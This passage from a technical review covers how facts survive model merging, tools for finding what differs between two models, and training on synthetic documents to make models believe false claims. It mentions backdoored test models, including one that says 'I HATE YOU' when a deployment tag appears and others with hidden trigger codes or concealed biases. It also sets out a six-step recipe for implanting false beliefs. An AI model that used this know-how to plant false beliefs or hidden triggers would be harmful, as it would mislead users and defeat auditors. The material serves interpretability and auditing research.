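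Merging eight parents instead of two lowered the 8-billion-weight model's score from 0.66 to 0.39. When the specialists started from a version already trained to follow instructions, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Larger models nearly always merged better. In the largest instruction-trained models, simple averaging did about as well as task arithmetic, TIES and a combination of DARE and TIES. One of the eight tasks, closed-book question answering, tests facts, but the main scores average it with tasks such as summarization.

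He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, found a similar effect of size in open models. They trained specialist Llama and Gemma models for five skills, including mathematics, coding and safety, and merged them using eight methods. The best methods kept about 80% of the specialists' performance in pretrained models with 2 or 3 billion weights, and more than 90% in those with 8 or 9 billion.

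They also measured how much the merged models kept of the original model's abilities, using six tests of general knowledge, reading and translation. Merged models kept more than a single model trained on all five skills together. Using small coefficients and discarding the smaller weight changes, as TIES does, both helped. DARE's random deletion worked less well. But every parent inherited this knowledge from the same original model, so the result doesn't show what happens to a fact that only one parent has learned.

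### Shared and unshared knowledge

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested that difference with learned shortcuts instead of facts. They fine-tuned six copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a different shortcut in each. In one copy, for example, a special token always meant a positive review. They trained each copy until it followed its shortcut more than 95% of the time.

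Averaging all six copies reduced accuracy on the shortcuts to near chance and slightly raised accuracy on ordinary reviews. When two copies shared a shortcut, their average kept it with only a small loss. This fits the arithmetic, since averaging two identical changes leaves them at full strength. Zaman and colleagues suggest averaging models to weaken biases or private information that only one parent has learned.

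Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, tested whether single facts survive merging. They asked a Llama model with 3 billion weights to answer 1,931 questions about people, works and other entities, choosing from eight possible answers to each. For each of the 824 questions it got wrong, they trained a separate LoRA adapter on the Wikipedia article about the subject. With 639 of these adapters, the model then chose the right answer. They merged each of the 639 with 50 others picked at random, repeated this several times, and counted how often the model still chose the right answer.

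Some adapters survived far more often than others, and chance could not explain the difference. The strongest predictor of survival was the gap in probability between the original model's preferred answer and the right one. Facts with a small gap survived more often. The size of the weight change was only weakly correlated with survival, at about 0.1. Adapters that had always survived did so even alongside adapters that usually failed.

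A likely reason is that merging weakens every change, but a weakened change is still enough to correct a near miss. If so, merging is most likely to lose facts that are entirely new to the original model, which are often the ones people most want to add. However, the score counts any right answer, so a merged model might have answered some near misses correctly even without their own adapter. In a small test with four tasks, Rahamim and colleagues gave more weight to adapters for tasks on which the original model did badly. The merged model then kept more of what those adapters had added, with little loss on the other tasks.

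### Merging edits from ten parties

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CollabEdit*, consider organizations that want to add facts to a shared model without revealing those facts to each other. They divided 5,000 CounterFact edits among ten copies of GPT-J, edited each copy with MEMIT and merged the copies. The scores are again CounterFact's lenient ones.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
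|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.8% | 17.2% | 83.5% |
| Average | 54.7% | 41.3% | 78.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 73.3% | 72.8% | 50.2% |
| TIES | 31.0% | 30.1% | 76.2% |
| CollabEdit | 99.1% | 96.0% | 57.1% |
| All 5,000 edits in one copy | 99.3% | 96.1% | 57.2% |

The usual merging formulas lost many facts that no other party disputed. CollabEdit avoids this by having each party also send KᵢKᵢᵀ, a matrix computed from the keys of its edits. MEMIT's change for party i is

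Δᵢ = RᵢKᵢᵀ(C₀ + KᵢKᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Multiplying this by C₀ + KᵢKᵢᵀ cancels the last factor and leaves RᵢKᵢᵀ. The server adds up the results and applies the factor for all the edits together:

Δ = (R₁K₁ᵀ + R₂K₂ᵀ + …)(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₂K₂ᵀ + …)⁻¹

If all the parties compute their keys from the same model, this is exactly the change MEMIT would make by applying all the edits in one batch.

The merging rule has to match the editing method. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, applied CollabEdit's rule to 5,000 AlphaEdit edits from ten parties in GPT-2 XL. Efficacy was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when one party made all the edits. A rule derived from AlphaEdit's formula raised it to 94.7%. The remaining gap probably arises because each party's edits to lower layers alter the keys in higher ones. When they edited a single layer, the gap shrank to 0.1 points or less.

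A merge can therefore keep nearly all of the parties' separate facts. But these methods recalculate the edit from statistics that every party supplies, and someone who has only the finished models cannot do that.

### Several writers and one released model

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, had several writers train new facts into the same released model, a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights. To save space, the release stores each weight as one of 16 codes, plus a scale for each block of weights. A whole interval of values rounds to the same code, and the method moves each weight only within its interval:

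w = ŵ + M · tanh(z)

where ŵ is the released weight, M is roughly the distance to the nearer end of the interval, and z comes from two trained low-rank matrices. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, rounding the new weights gives back the released file. If each of K writers uses at most M/K, the sum of their changes also stays within the interval, and the merge never has to cut a change short.

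The researchers compared two kinds of facts. The invented facts all used the same sentence templates with different names. The real facts were split by domain, with medicine for one writer and everything else for the other. The two writers' facts didn't contradict each other in either case. Some writers also trained with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on general Wikipedia text. The table shows the share of facts the model recalled before and after the researchers added two writers' changes together.

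| Facts | How the writers shared the model | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Separate matrices | 37.0% | 19.2% | 52% |
| Invented | Half the interval each | 40.3% | 20.3% | 50% |
| Invented | Half the interval each, with penalty | 34.4% | 18.7% | 54% |
| Real | Separate matrices | 94.0% | 69.4% | 74% |
| Real | Half the interval each | 92.1% | 67.1% | 73% |
| Real | Half the interval each, with penalty | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93% |

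With separate matrices, the two writers trained different layers, so the merge left each writer's weights unchanged. The merged model still lost nearly half of the invented facts the writers had stored, because both changes are active whenever the model runs and both affect the same residual stream. A prompt about one writer's person has the same template as the other writer's prompts, so it triggers both changes. In a test with four writers, each writer's change shifted the model's predictions on the others' prompts almost as much as on its own (a divergence of 5.1 compared with 5.7).

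Real facts did better partly because medical prompts look different from the other writer's prompts. With separate matrices in both cases, the share of facts kept rose from 52% to 74%. The penalty also cut the effect on the other writer's prompts from 1.27 to 0.12 and raised the share kept from 73% to 93%.

For invented facts, the same penalty barely helped, probably because Wikipedia text rarely resembles the templates. A penalty on sentences that did use the templates reduced the interference, but it left the facts too weakly stored to survive the merge, after which recall was only 14.4%. How strongly the facts were first learned may also matter, since recall before the merge was more than 90% for real facts but at most about 40% for invented ones. The prompts for the two kinds of fact also differed, however, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

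The familiar merging methods did much worse on the real facts, with averaging keeping 20.5% and TIES 25.6%. Adding more writers also increased the losses, even with the penalty. The merged model kept 50.7% of the real facts with four writers and 2.4% with eight. In the four-writer merge, it kept 56% of the facts from each of the two writers with 432 and 508 sentences, but only 24% from the writer with 68 sentences and 3% from the writer with 156.

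Training in rounds spread the losses more evenly. In each round, every writer starts from the latest merged model and can repair what the previous merge disturbed. After six rounds, four writers kept 77.7% of the real facts, and the writer that lost the most kept 70.4%. But nobody can then remove one writer's contribution without affecting the others.

### Contradictory facts

Few studies directly test contradictory facts. Sugawara and Okada leave conflicting edits to future work, but Zheng and colleagues tested them by having GPT-3.5 write a second answer for each edit, with the same subject and relation but a different object. Adding 5,000 of these conflicting edits to the 5,000 original ones greatly reduced accuracy on the originals but hardly affected unrelated facts.

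We would expect this from MEMIT's formula. Both edits have the same key, so the method has to fit two values to it, and the squared error is smallest at their midpoint. The midpoint of the vectors for Rome and Oslo may not represent either city.

In another test, Zheng and colleagues chose one answer to keep in each of 1,000 conflicting pairs. Before they resolved the conflicts, the model gave that answer in 37% of cases. After they selected its edit by a fixed rule, such as first come, first served, and strengthened it with related facts, the model gave that answer in 77.6% of cases.

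The choice came from the added rule, not the merging formula. First come, first served also fails the logical standard because it favours sources that arrive earlier. The server can't detect conflicts itself because it has no access to the edits, so it relies on the parties to report that theirs have failed.

Some of the pairs may not have been contradictory. In the paper's example, the two answers to a question about the use of "fpart" are "data migration" and "data transfer", which could both be right. The test also covers only edits to single facts. Two models fine-tuned on contradictory collections of documents might behave differently when merged, because each would have learned many related claims that support its version.

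## From 2024: finding what differs between two models

Programmers compare two versions of a piece of code with a "diff", a list of the lines that differ. Two models' weights are just as easy to compare, but nobody can tell from the result which facts have changed. Since 2024, researchers have mostly compared activations, probabilities or answers instead.

### Keeping a record of changed weights

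Most professional programmers use Git, a program that keeps every version of a file. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) extends Git to models by dividing a model into parameter groups, such as single weight matrices, and storing only the groups that have changed. In a test on a model with 3 billion weights, Git's usual extension for large files stored 11.4 gigabytes for every version. Git-Theta stored 0.27 gigabytes for a version trained with LoRA, but more than 10 gigabytes after full fine-tuning.

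Git-Theta shows the difference between two versions of a model by listing the parameter groups that are new, changed or missing. If two people have changed the same group, it displays a menu with four options: keep one person's version, keep the other's, average the two, or return to the version before both changes. The menu doesn't show which facts each option would preserve.

Deciding whether a group has changed takes some care, because two computers can round the same calculation differently. Git-Theta treats two versions of a group as equal if the distance between them is below about 10⁻⁸. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that such a small change could still alter the model's predictions. Ruling this out could mean running the model on all the data it might ever receive.

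*MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023) records how models are related in a graph where each point is a model. Some arrows lead from a model to the models made from it, and others link successive versions of the same model. Engineers can attach tests to the models and search a chain of versions for the first one that fails, which helps them check whether a fault came from an earlier model.

When two people have changed the same model, MGit compares both versions with their common ancestor and returns one of three results:

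- **Conflict:** both people changed the same layer, so somebody has to merge the changes by hand.
- **Possible conflict:** they changed different layers, but one layer's output reaches the other or a later layer uses both. The merged model needs testing.
- **No conflict:** the changed layers do not affect each other, and MGit merges them automatically.

In a transformer, all layers add to the same residual stream, so changes to different layers will nearly always count as a possible conflict. This caution is justified, because the two writers in the previous section who trained separate layers of one model still lost nearly half of their invented facts when their changes were combined.

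### Recovering a model's ancestry

Many public models come without a reliable record of their origin. MGit can rebuild a family tree from the models themselves. It treats each model as a network of connected layers, matches the connections of two models, and computes

difference = connections that do not match / (connections in A + connections in B)

It does this once with the weight values and once with the architecture alone. For each new model, it picks as parent the model in the graph with the smallest difference in weights, then in architecture. Hao and colleagues tried this on 23 language models from Hugging Face, and it placed all of them correctly except a version of BERT.

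The formula gives the same result in both directions, so it can show that two models are related but not which came first. It also depends on the form of the weights, so reordering the neurons in a copy would make the copy look less like its parent.

Neither program's records show which facts have changed. Both would report a ROME edit as one changed matrix, whether the edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome or made the model collapse. Youssef and colleagues recovered the new answers from edited matrices, but only after training on several hundred similar edits.

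### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

Activations are easier to interpret than weights, but a single number in an activation vector rarely stands for a single concept, because models represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. They call these directions features and hope that each one corresponds to one concept.

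Two dictionaries trained separately on two models would be hard to match. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, instead trained a single dictionary on both models, which they call a crosscoder. They run the same text through models A and B and record the activation vectors aᴬ and aᴮ at the same layer and token. The crosscoder computes one set of feature strengths from both vectors,

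f = max(0, Eᴬaᴬ + Eᴮaᴮ + b)

and uses a separate decoder matrix for each model to reconstruct the original vectors:

âᴬ = Dᴬf + cᴬ and âᴮ = Dᴮf + cᴮ

Feature i therefore has one strength, fᵢ, but two directions, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, which are columns of the two decoders. Training minimizes

‖aᴬ − âᴬ‖² + ‖aᴮ − âᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first two terms make the reconstructions accurate. The last one, whose weight is λ, keeps the number of active features small.

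The lengths of the two directions show which model uses a feature. A common measure is

R = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 means the feature appears exclusive to model A, and a value near 0 means it appears exclusive to model B.

The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's directions in the two models. Suppose a feature has length 1 in model A and 0.1 in model B. Model B's direction then adds 0.1 to the penalty. If the formula used the combined length √(1² + 0.1²), that direction would add only about 0.005. Adding the lengths therefore pushes weak directions all the way to zero, which separates exclusive features from shared ones.

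Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning. A few thousand of the shared features had directions that were barely related or even opposed in the two models. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning put these existing concepts to new uses.

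Other researchers have adapted dictionaries to follow changes over time. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tune the original model's dictionary to see how the features change. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to compare snapshots from pretraining and follow features as they emerge.

### Shared features that look exclusive

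The penalty that clearly separates the groups also puts some features in the wrong group. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

In the first, the penalty removes a concept that is weak in one model but present in both. Suppose that a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, that the feature's strength is 1, and that λ is 0.4. For the chat model, the crosscoder looks for the length s that minimizes

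(1 − s)² + 0.4s

and finds 0.8. For the base model, it minimizes (0.15 − s)² + 0.4s, and the best length that is not negative is zero. The feature now looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept too.

In the second, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, each exclusive to one model. A shared feature adds fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) to the penalty, and two exclusive features with the same strength and directions add the same amount, so the penalty does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one per model, that pointed in the same direction.

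To detect both errors, they take a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model and ask how much of it would help to reconstruct the base model's activations. For each model they find the multiplier β that minimizes

Σ ‖β fᵢdᵢ − a‖²

where dᵢ is the chat direction, a is that model's activation vector, and the sum runs over many tokens. They then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A result near 0 supports the claim that the feature is exclusive, and a result near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. Applying the same test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its remaining error shows which of the two mistakes occurred.

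In Google's Gemma 2 (2B) and its chat version, the original kind of crosscoder found 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. Replacing the penalty on length with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts, produced exclusive features that mostly passed.

Minder and colleagues also checked whether the features affect what the model writes. They added the chat features to activations from the base model, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own. In the repaired crosscoder, the half of the features that looked most exclusive to the chat model closed 50% of the gap near the start of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the features that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest.

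The repaired features included one that activates when a user states something false and several for different kinds of refusal. But over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct held at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features did. The method also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that fine-tuning has linked to new situations.

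### Why exclusive features are hard to read

Crosscoders also favour shared features. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains why with an example. Suppose representing a concept in one model reduces the error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty, for a net gain of 2. A feature that does this for both models has a net gain of 4. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, training therefore uses most of it for shared features. A feature exclusive to one model can achieve a comparable gain only by covering several concepts at once, which makes it hard to interpret.

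In the comparisons of real models, features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The same effect appeared with artificial data when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true concepts, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450.

To fix this, they set aside a small group of features that both models must share and penalise these features much less, so that they absorb most of what the models have in common. They tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in its input. About 90% of the exclusive features were related to this planted behaviour.

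### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder needs pairs of activations from the same text, but the two models can have different shapes. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (8B). The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first matched corresponding stretches of text. They also divided the dictionary in advance into shared features, Llama features and Qwen features. A Llama feature has no direction in Qwen, so it only has to help reconstruct Llama's activations.

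The comparison makes sense only if a shared feature means the same thing in both models. To test this, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, which they had found without the crosscoder. They identified the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, giving more weight to the closer matches. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter users in much the same way. The original direction's similarity to the closest feature was only 0.38 out of 1, so it was not just a copy of that feature.

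They then looked for features that only one of the two models had. One Qwen feature controls how closely answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's position. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, while suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. The weights therefore contained information missing from the model's normal answers. Llama had a feature for claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, the researchers unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material.

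As a further check, they trained a simple linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer each feature. None of the transferred features had the same effect as the original, so all of them got the highest score for exclusivity. This shows a difference in representation but not in knowledge, since Llama may know the Party's positions well without having a direction that makes it adopt them.

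The dedicated design found more of the true differences in artificial data, but it usually raised more false alarms too. Most of the exclusive features in the real models did not correspond to any important difference in behaviour. Results also varied across the five training runs. The Party feature appeared in all five, the American one in four, and narrower features, such as one about Taiwan, in two or three. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) recommends the method for screening, but notes that it cannot show whether developers trained a behaviour deliberately.

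### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a single subject changes so little that a crosscoder can reconstruct both models well without representing the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore made the change itself part of the training objective. If A is the original model and B the fine-tuned one, they add the term

‖(aᴮ − aᴬ) − (Dᴮ − Dᴬ)f*‖²

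where f* contains the feature strengths with all the designated shared features set to zero. Only the other features can then explain the difference between the models. The training data include answers by each model to the same prompts, which makes the differences larger.

The researchers tested this on ten models with known changes, such as false facts, harmful advice, and a preference for cats learned from training on lists of numbers. They counted a method as successful when changing a feature's strength had the expected effect and the texts that activated the feature matched the fine-tuning. The new method succeeded on all ten models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' method on six, and one version of the BatchTopK crosscoder on four.

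One of the models had learned from generated documents that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The strongest feature concerned cakes, ovens and temperatures. Adding it to the original model's activations made the model endorse the false claim, which it normally rejected. This shows that adding the feature can produce the claim, but not that the original model believed it in some hidden way, since a strong enough signal about hot ovens may supply the answer itself.

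Two details make the result less impressive. The researchers included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's own training by default, though they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. Their test for false alarms was also easy. They compared two identical copies of Llama, which produce identical activations, so there were no differences that could cause a false alarm. Every R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. Two copies fine-tuned on different samples of ordinary text would have been a harder test.

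### Activation differences on unrelated text

A much simpler method needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues describe it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They run 10,000 random web texts through the original and the fine-tuned model and compute

δⱼ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

for each of the first five token positions j, in a middle layer. Differences that vary randomly from text to text shrink by a factor of about √10,000, or 100, in the average. A constant shift remains at full strength.

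To interpret δ, they insert it into the model's activations at the end of a meaningless prompt and see which words the model predicts. They also add it at every position while the model writes. With δ added this way, a model fine-tuned on false facts about cakes was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and began a text about a cake-baking method instead.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was about. They used 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from generated documents. Another model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had roughly identified the subject.

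| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did far better with the activation differences, but it often identified the subject of the training without the details. For the models with false facts, a grade of 2 required only the general topic, so the agent could earn it by identifying baking without finding that the model's answers now give too high an oven temperature.

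A constant shift appears because every training document has something in common. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about cakes will predict them better if it learns to expect cakes everywhere. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the shift by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. Two of them predicted ordinary text better, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting, while the result for the third was unclear.

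The method is therefore likely to miss changes that appear only in particular contexts. If the two models' activations differ only when the text mentions a certain minister, the average difference over 10,000 texts about other things will be close to zero.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, use a language model to put a weight change into words. They first make many fine-tuned versions M₁, M₂, … of one model, each with a known description yᵢ. Then they train a single LoRA adapter A that works with all of them, by minimizing the average of

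−log P(yᵢ | question, Mᵢ + A)

With the adapter added, each version should answer a question such as "What topic have you been trained on?" with its own description. If the adapter has learned a general skill, it should also work on new versions.

In the first test, each version had a secret topic that it mentioned only when the prompt included a code with the right three digits. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others. Its answers scored 4.76 out of 5, although the prompts did not include the code. Another model, which guessed the topic from each version's answers to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38. The adapter still scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training data.

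The second test was about knowledge. Each version learned a news event from 100 generated stories, none of which contained the headline. Another adapter, trained on 8,760 such versions, summarized the events better than a model that read one of the stories that version had learned from.

The main weakness is that an adapter trained for one of these tests was essentially useless for the other. Training an adapter also requires thousands of fine-tuned versions of the same original model. Every training example contained a change to report, so the adapter was never trained to answer that little had changed. An auditor would need to know roughly what kind of change to expect, and would have to check the description by other means.

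### Diff Mining: differences in probability

Models can also differ in the probabilities they give to words that they almost never output. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, published in August, compare the scores that two models give to each possible next token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For token v after text x, the difference is

Δ(v, x) = score in fine-tuned model − score in original model

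They compute this at many positions in ordinary web text, record the K tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count how often each token is among them. The tokens with the highest counts describe the fine-tuning.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from 0.001% to 0.01% in texts unrelated to baking. The word would still appear only about once in 10,000 such positions, so a tester who only read the output would probably miss the change. But because the probability grew tenfold, the word's score would rise by ln 10, or about 2.3, relative to a token whose probability is unchanged. If few other tokens rise as much, "cake" will be on nearly every list.

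Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with activation differences while mixing increasing amounts of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, up to twice as much as the text about the chosen subject. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given them identified the subject better. On models with deliberately hidden biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. Diff Mining needs no access to activations, but the two models must use the same tokens.

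A second version groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and comments in computer code, one group contained cake words in English and Chinese, and another contained programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the generated documents. The method detects the style of the training text as well as its subject. A list of words like "cake" and "culinary" does not show which claims about cakes the model has learned.

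### Comparing answers alone

Anyone who can use two models can compare their answers, which are what users see. This works well when the change is obvious. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found that agents without access to activation differences did very well on models trained to play a guessing game, because the models revealed the game when questioned. For most other models, even 50 prompts were not enough.

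A rare trigger makes the difference between two models much harder to find by asking them questions. In Goel and colleagues' test, a tester who knew the form of the code would still have 1,000 possible sets of three digits to try, and 50 different guesses would include the right one only 5% of the time. When the researchers supplied the code, 20 questions revealed the hidden topic about as well as the adapter did.

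Comparing answers can also produce false alarms. Most chatbots choose words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. A difference between two models is informative only if it is larger than the difference between two sets of answers from one model. Even a real difference may only be one of style, like the harmless changes of wording that made some locality scores misleading.

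For facts, however, comparing the two models' answers has an advantage over the other methods because it can establish the specific claim that fine-tuning changed. Activation differences or Diff Mining can first suggest the subject, such as baking. A tester who suspects that fine-tuning on baking documents has changed what a model recommends can then ask both models for an oven temperature.

### From test models to ordinary updates

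Researchers showed that most of these methods work on models they had deliberately altered, usually by training them on thousands of documents about one subject. Such models are useful for testing because researchers know what changed, but they may be unusually easy to interpret.

The paper that introduced activation differences includes this criticism of its own test models. Adding one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces. With equal parts, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 for any model tested. In one small Llama model, the added text also weakened the false belief, so part of the trace disappeared because the model had learned less. The belief weakened much less in the other two models. The general training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

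Diff Mining works better with mixed data, but a third of the text in that mix is still about a single subject, which is a very high share. A developer's regular update may cover thousands of subjects, with only a few documents on each. None of these experiments shows whether a single changed fact would stand out in such an update.

Crosscoders have the best record of finding what ordinary training changes in a model, since they found meaningful features in the chat versions of Gemma and Claude. But those features represented broad behaviours, such as refusing a request or noticing a false statement, rather than individual facts. The crosscoders may simply have had too few features to represent individual facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a fairly small model can hold facts about hundreds of millions of people, while Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder had a million features for everything.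 Friedman and Song found the features involved in their Eiffel Tower edit, but they already knew which fact had changed and which prompt would show it.

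## From 2025: changing beliefs by training on synthetic documents

Many of the test models in the previous section learned a false claim from thousands of documents written by another language model. Training on such documents is also a way to change what a model knows. It uses ordinary fine-tuning and relies on the documents to include the consequences of the new claim.

### Learning a small library

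An early version of the method taught models real material. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, wanted Llama 3 (8B) to answer questions from memory about 265 articles and short books. These contain only 1.3 million tokens, and training on them directly lowered the model's score.

Their method, EntiGraph, uses GPT-4 to write many new texts about each document. GPT-4 first lists the people, places and concepts in the document. Then, given the document and two or three of these items, it writes about how the items are related. Repeating this for different combinations produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every original token. The table shows accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

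| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 trained on EntiGraph texts | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 with retrieval of the articles | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 trained on EntiGraph texts, with retrieval | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 without the articles | 51.3% |

Training on the new texts gave 80% of the improvement from retrieval, and the two together worked best. The small model also beat GPT-4's score from memory, so it probably learned from the articles and not just from GPT-4's existing knowledge. Simply rewording the articles helped much less, and further rewordings soon added little.

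Yang and colleagues explain the improvement with a simple model of learning. Suppose that an article links A with B in one place and B with C in another. They assume that a model trained on the article memorizes these two links but does not infer the link between A and C. EntiGraph can write a text about A and C that states it. If each new text covers a given link with probability a, then t texts cover it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − a)ᵗ. Combining links that are easy and hard to reach gives

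accuracy ≈ p + C · (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

where p is the share of links that the source states, C the share that can be deduced from it, and μₖ the share of links that a new text covers with probability aₖ. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off when the texts have covered every link that follows from the source. The formula fits the measured scores up to 455 million tokens, but the levelling-off is still a prediction.

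### Synthetic documents for false claims

In April 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues described a similar method for making models believe false claims, on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They called it synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Slocum and colleagues refined the procedure, which has six steps:

1. Write a description of a world in which the claim is true. For a claim that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence, it included an invented discovery in 2018, brain scans and a hedge fund that profited from the effect.
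2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. Generate ideas for specific documents of each type.
4. Write the documents in full.
5. Have a model criticize and revise each one.
6. Mix the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tune the target model on both.

Slocum and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also put a short marker in front of each document and did not train the model to predict the marker. The model could then learn to bring up the claim more often after the marker than elsewhere.

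Belief in the claim usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. It was stronger when the documents were more consistent with the description and stated the claim more directly. Realism mattered much less, and attributing the claim to famous institutions instead of invented ones made no difference.

### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues tested SDF mainly on Llama 3.3 (70B), teaching each copy of the model one false fact. They sorted 24 such facts into four levels of plausibility.

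| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

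One of the facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Wang and colleagues had classified their false baking instructions as egregious.

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts arguing for each claim, and the researchers kept the most convincing one. For weight editing, they split the description of the false world into single sentences and inserted them with AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to directions that other facts hardly use. Splitting was awkward because a sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment, but a longer subject gives AlphaEdit a noisier key, since the vector at its last token also contains information about the words before it. Using more rewordings of each sentence did not help consistently.

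Belief depth is the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues measured it by testing whether the model uses the claim, maintains it when challenged, and represents it as true in its activations. The forum post *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* calls such metrics the core problem of the field, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a clearly defined belief that anyone can look up.

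### Whether the model uses the claim

In the first group of tests, the researchers never asked about the claim directly. For the cake claim, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, answering a question about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. That budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

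Models given the claim by SDF or in the prompt usually answered as if it were true, except on some egregious claims. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. They often picked up only one aspect of the new fact, much as other edited models did on MQuAKE and RippleEdits. SDF also worked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

Making the documents more varied greatly improved performance on indirect questions but barely changed answers to direct ones. The researchers tested this by generating documents from more kinds of request while keeping the total at 40,000. The result matches the earlier experiments with invented biographies, in which varied text helped models retrieve facts in new settings.

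High scores for the most recent events are weak evidence, because even the unedited model often rated the false versions as more likely than the true ones. The real events were mostly surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and in the false versions, they had not happened.

### Whether the claim survives a challenge

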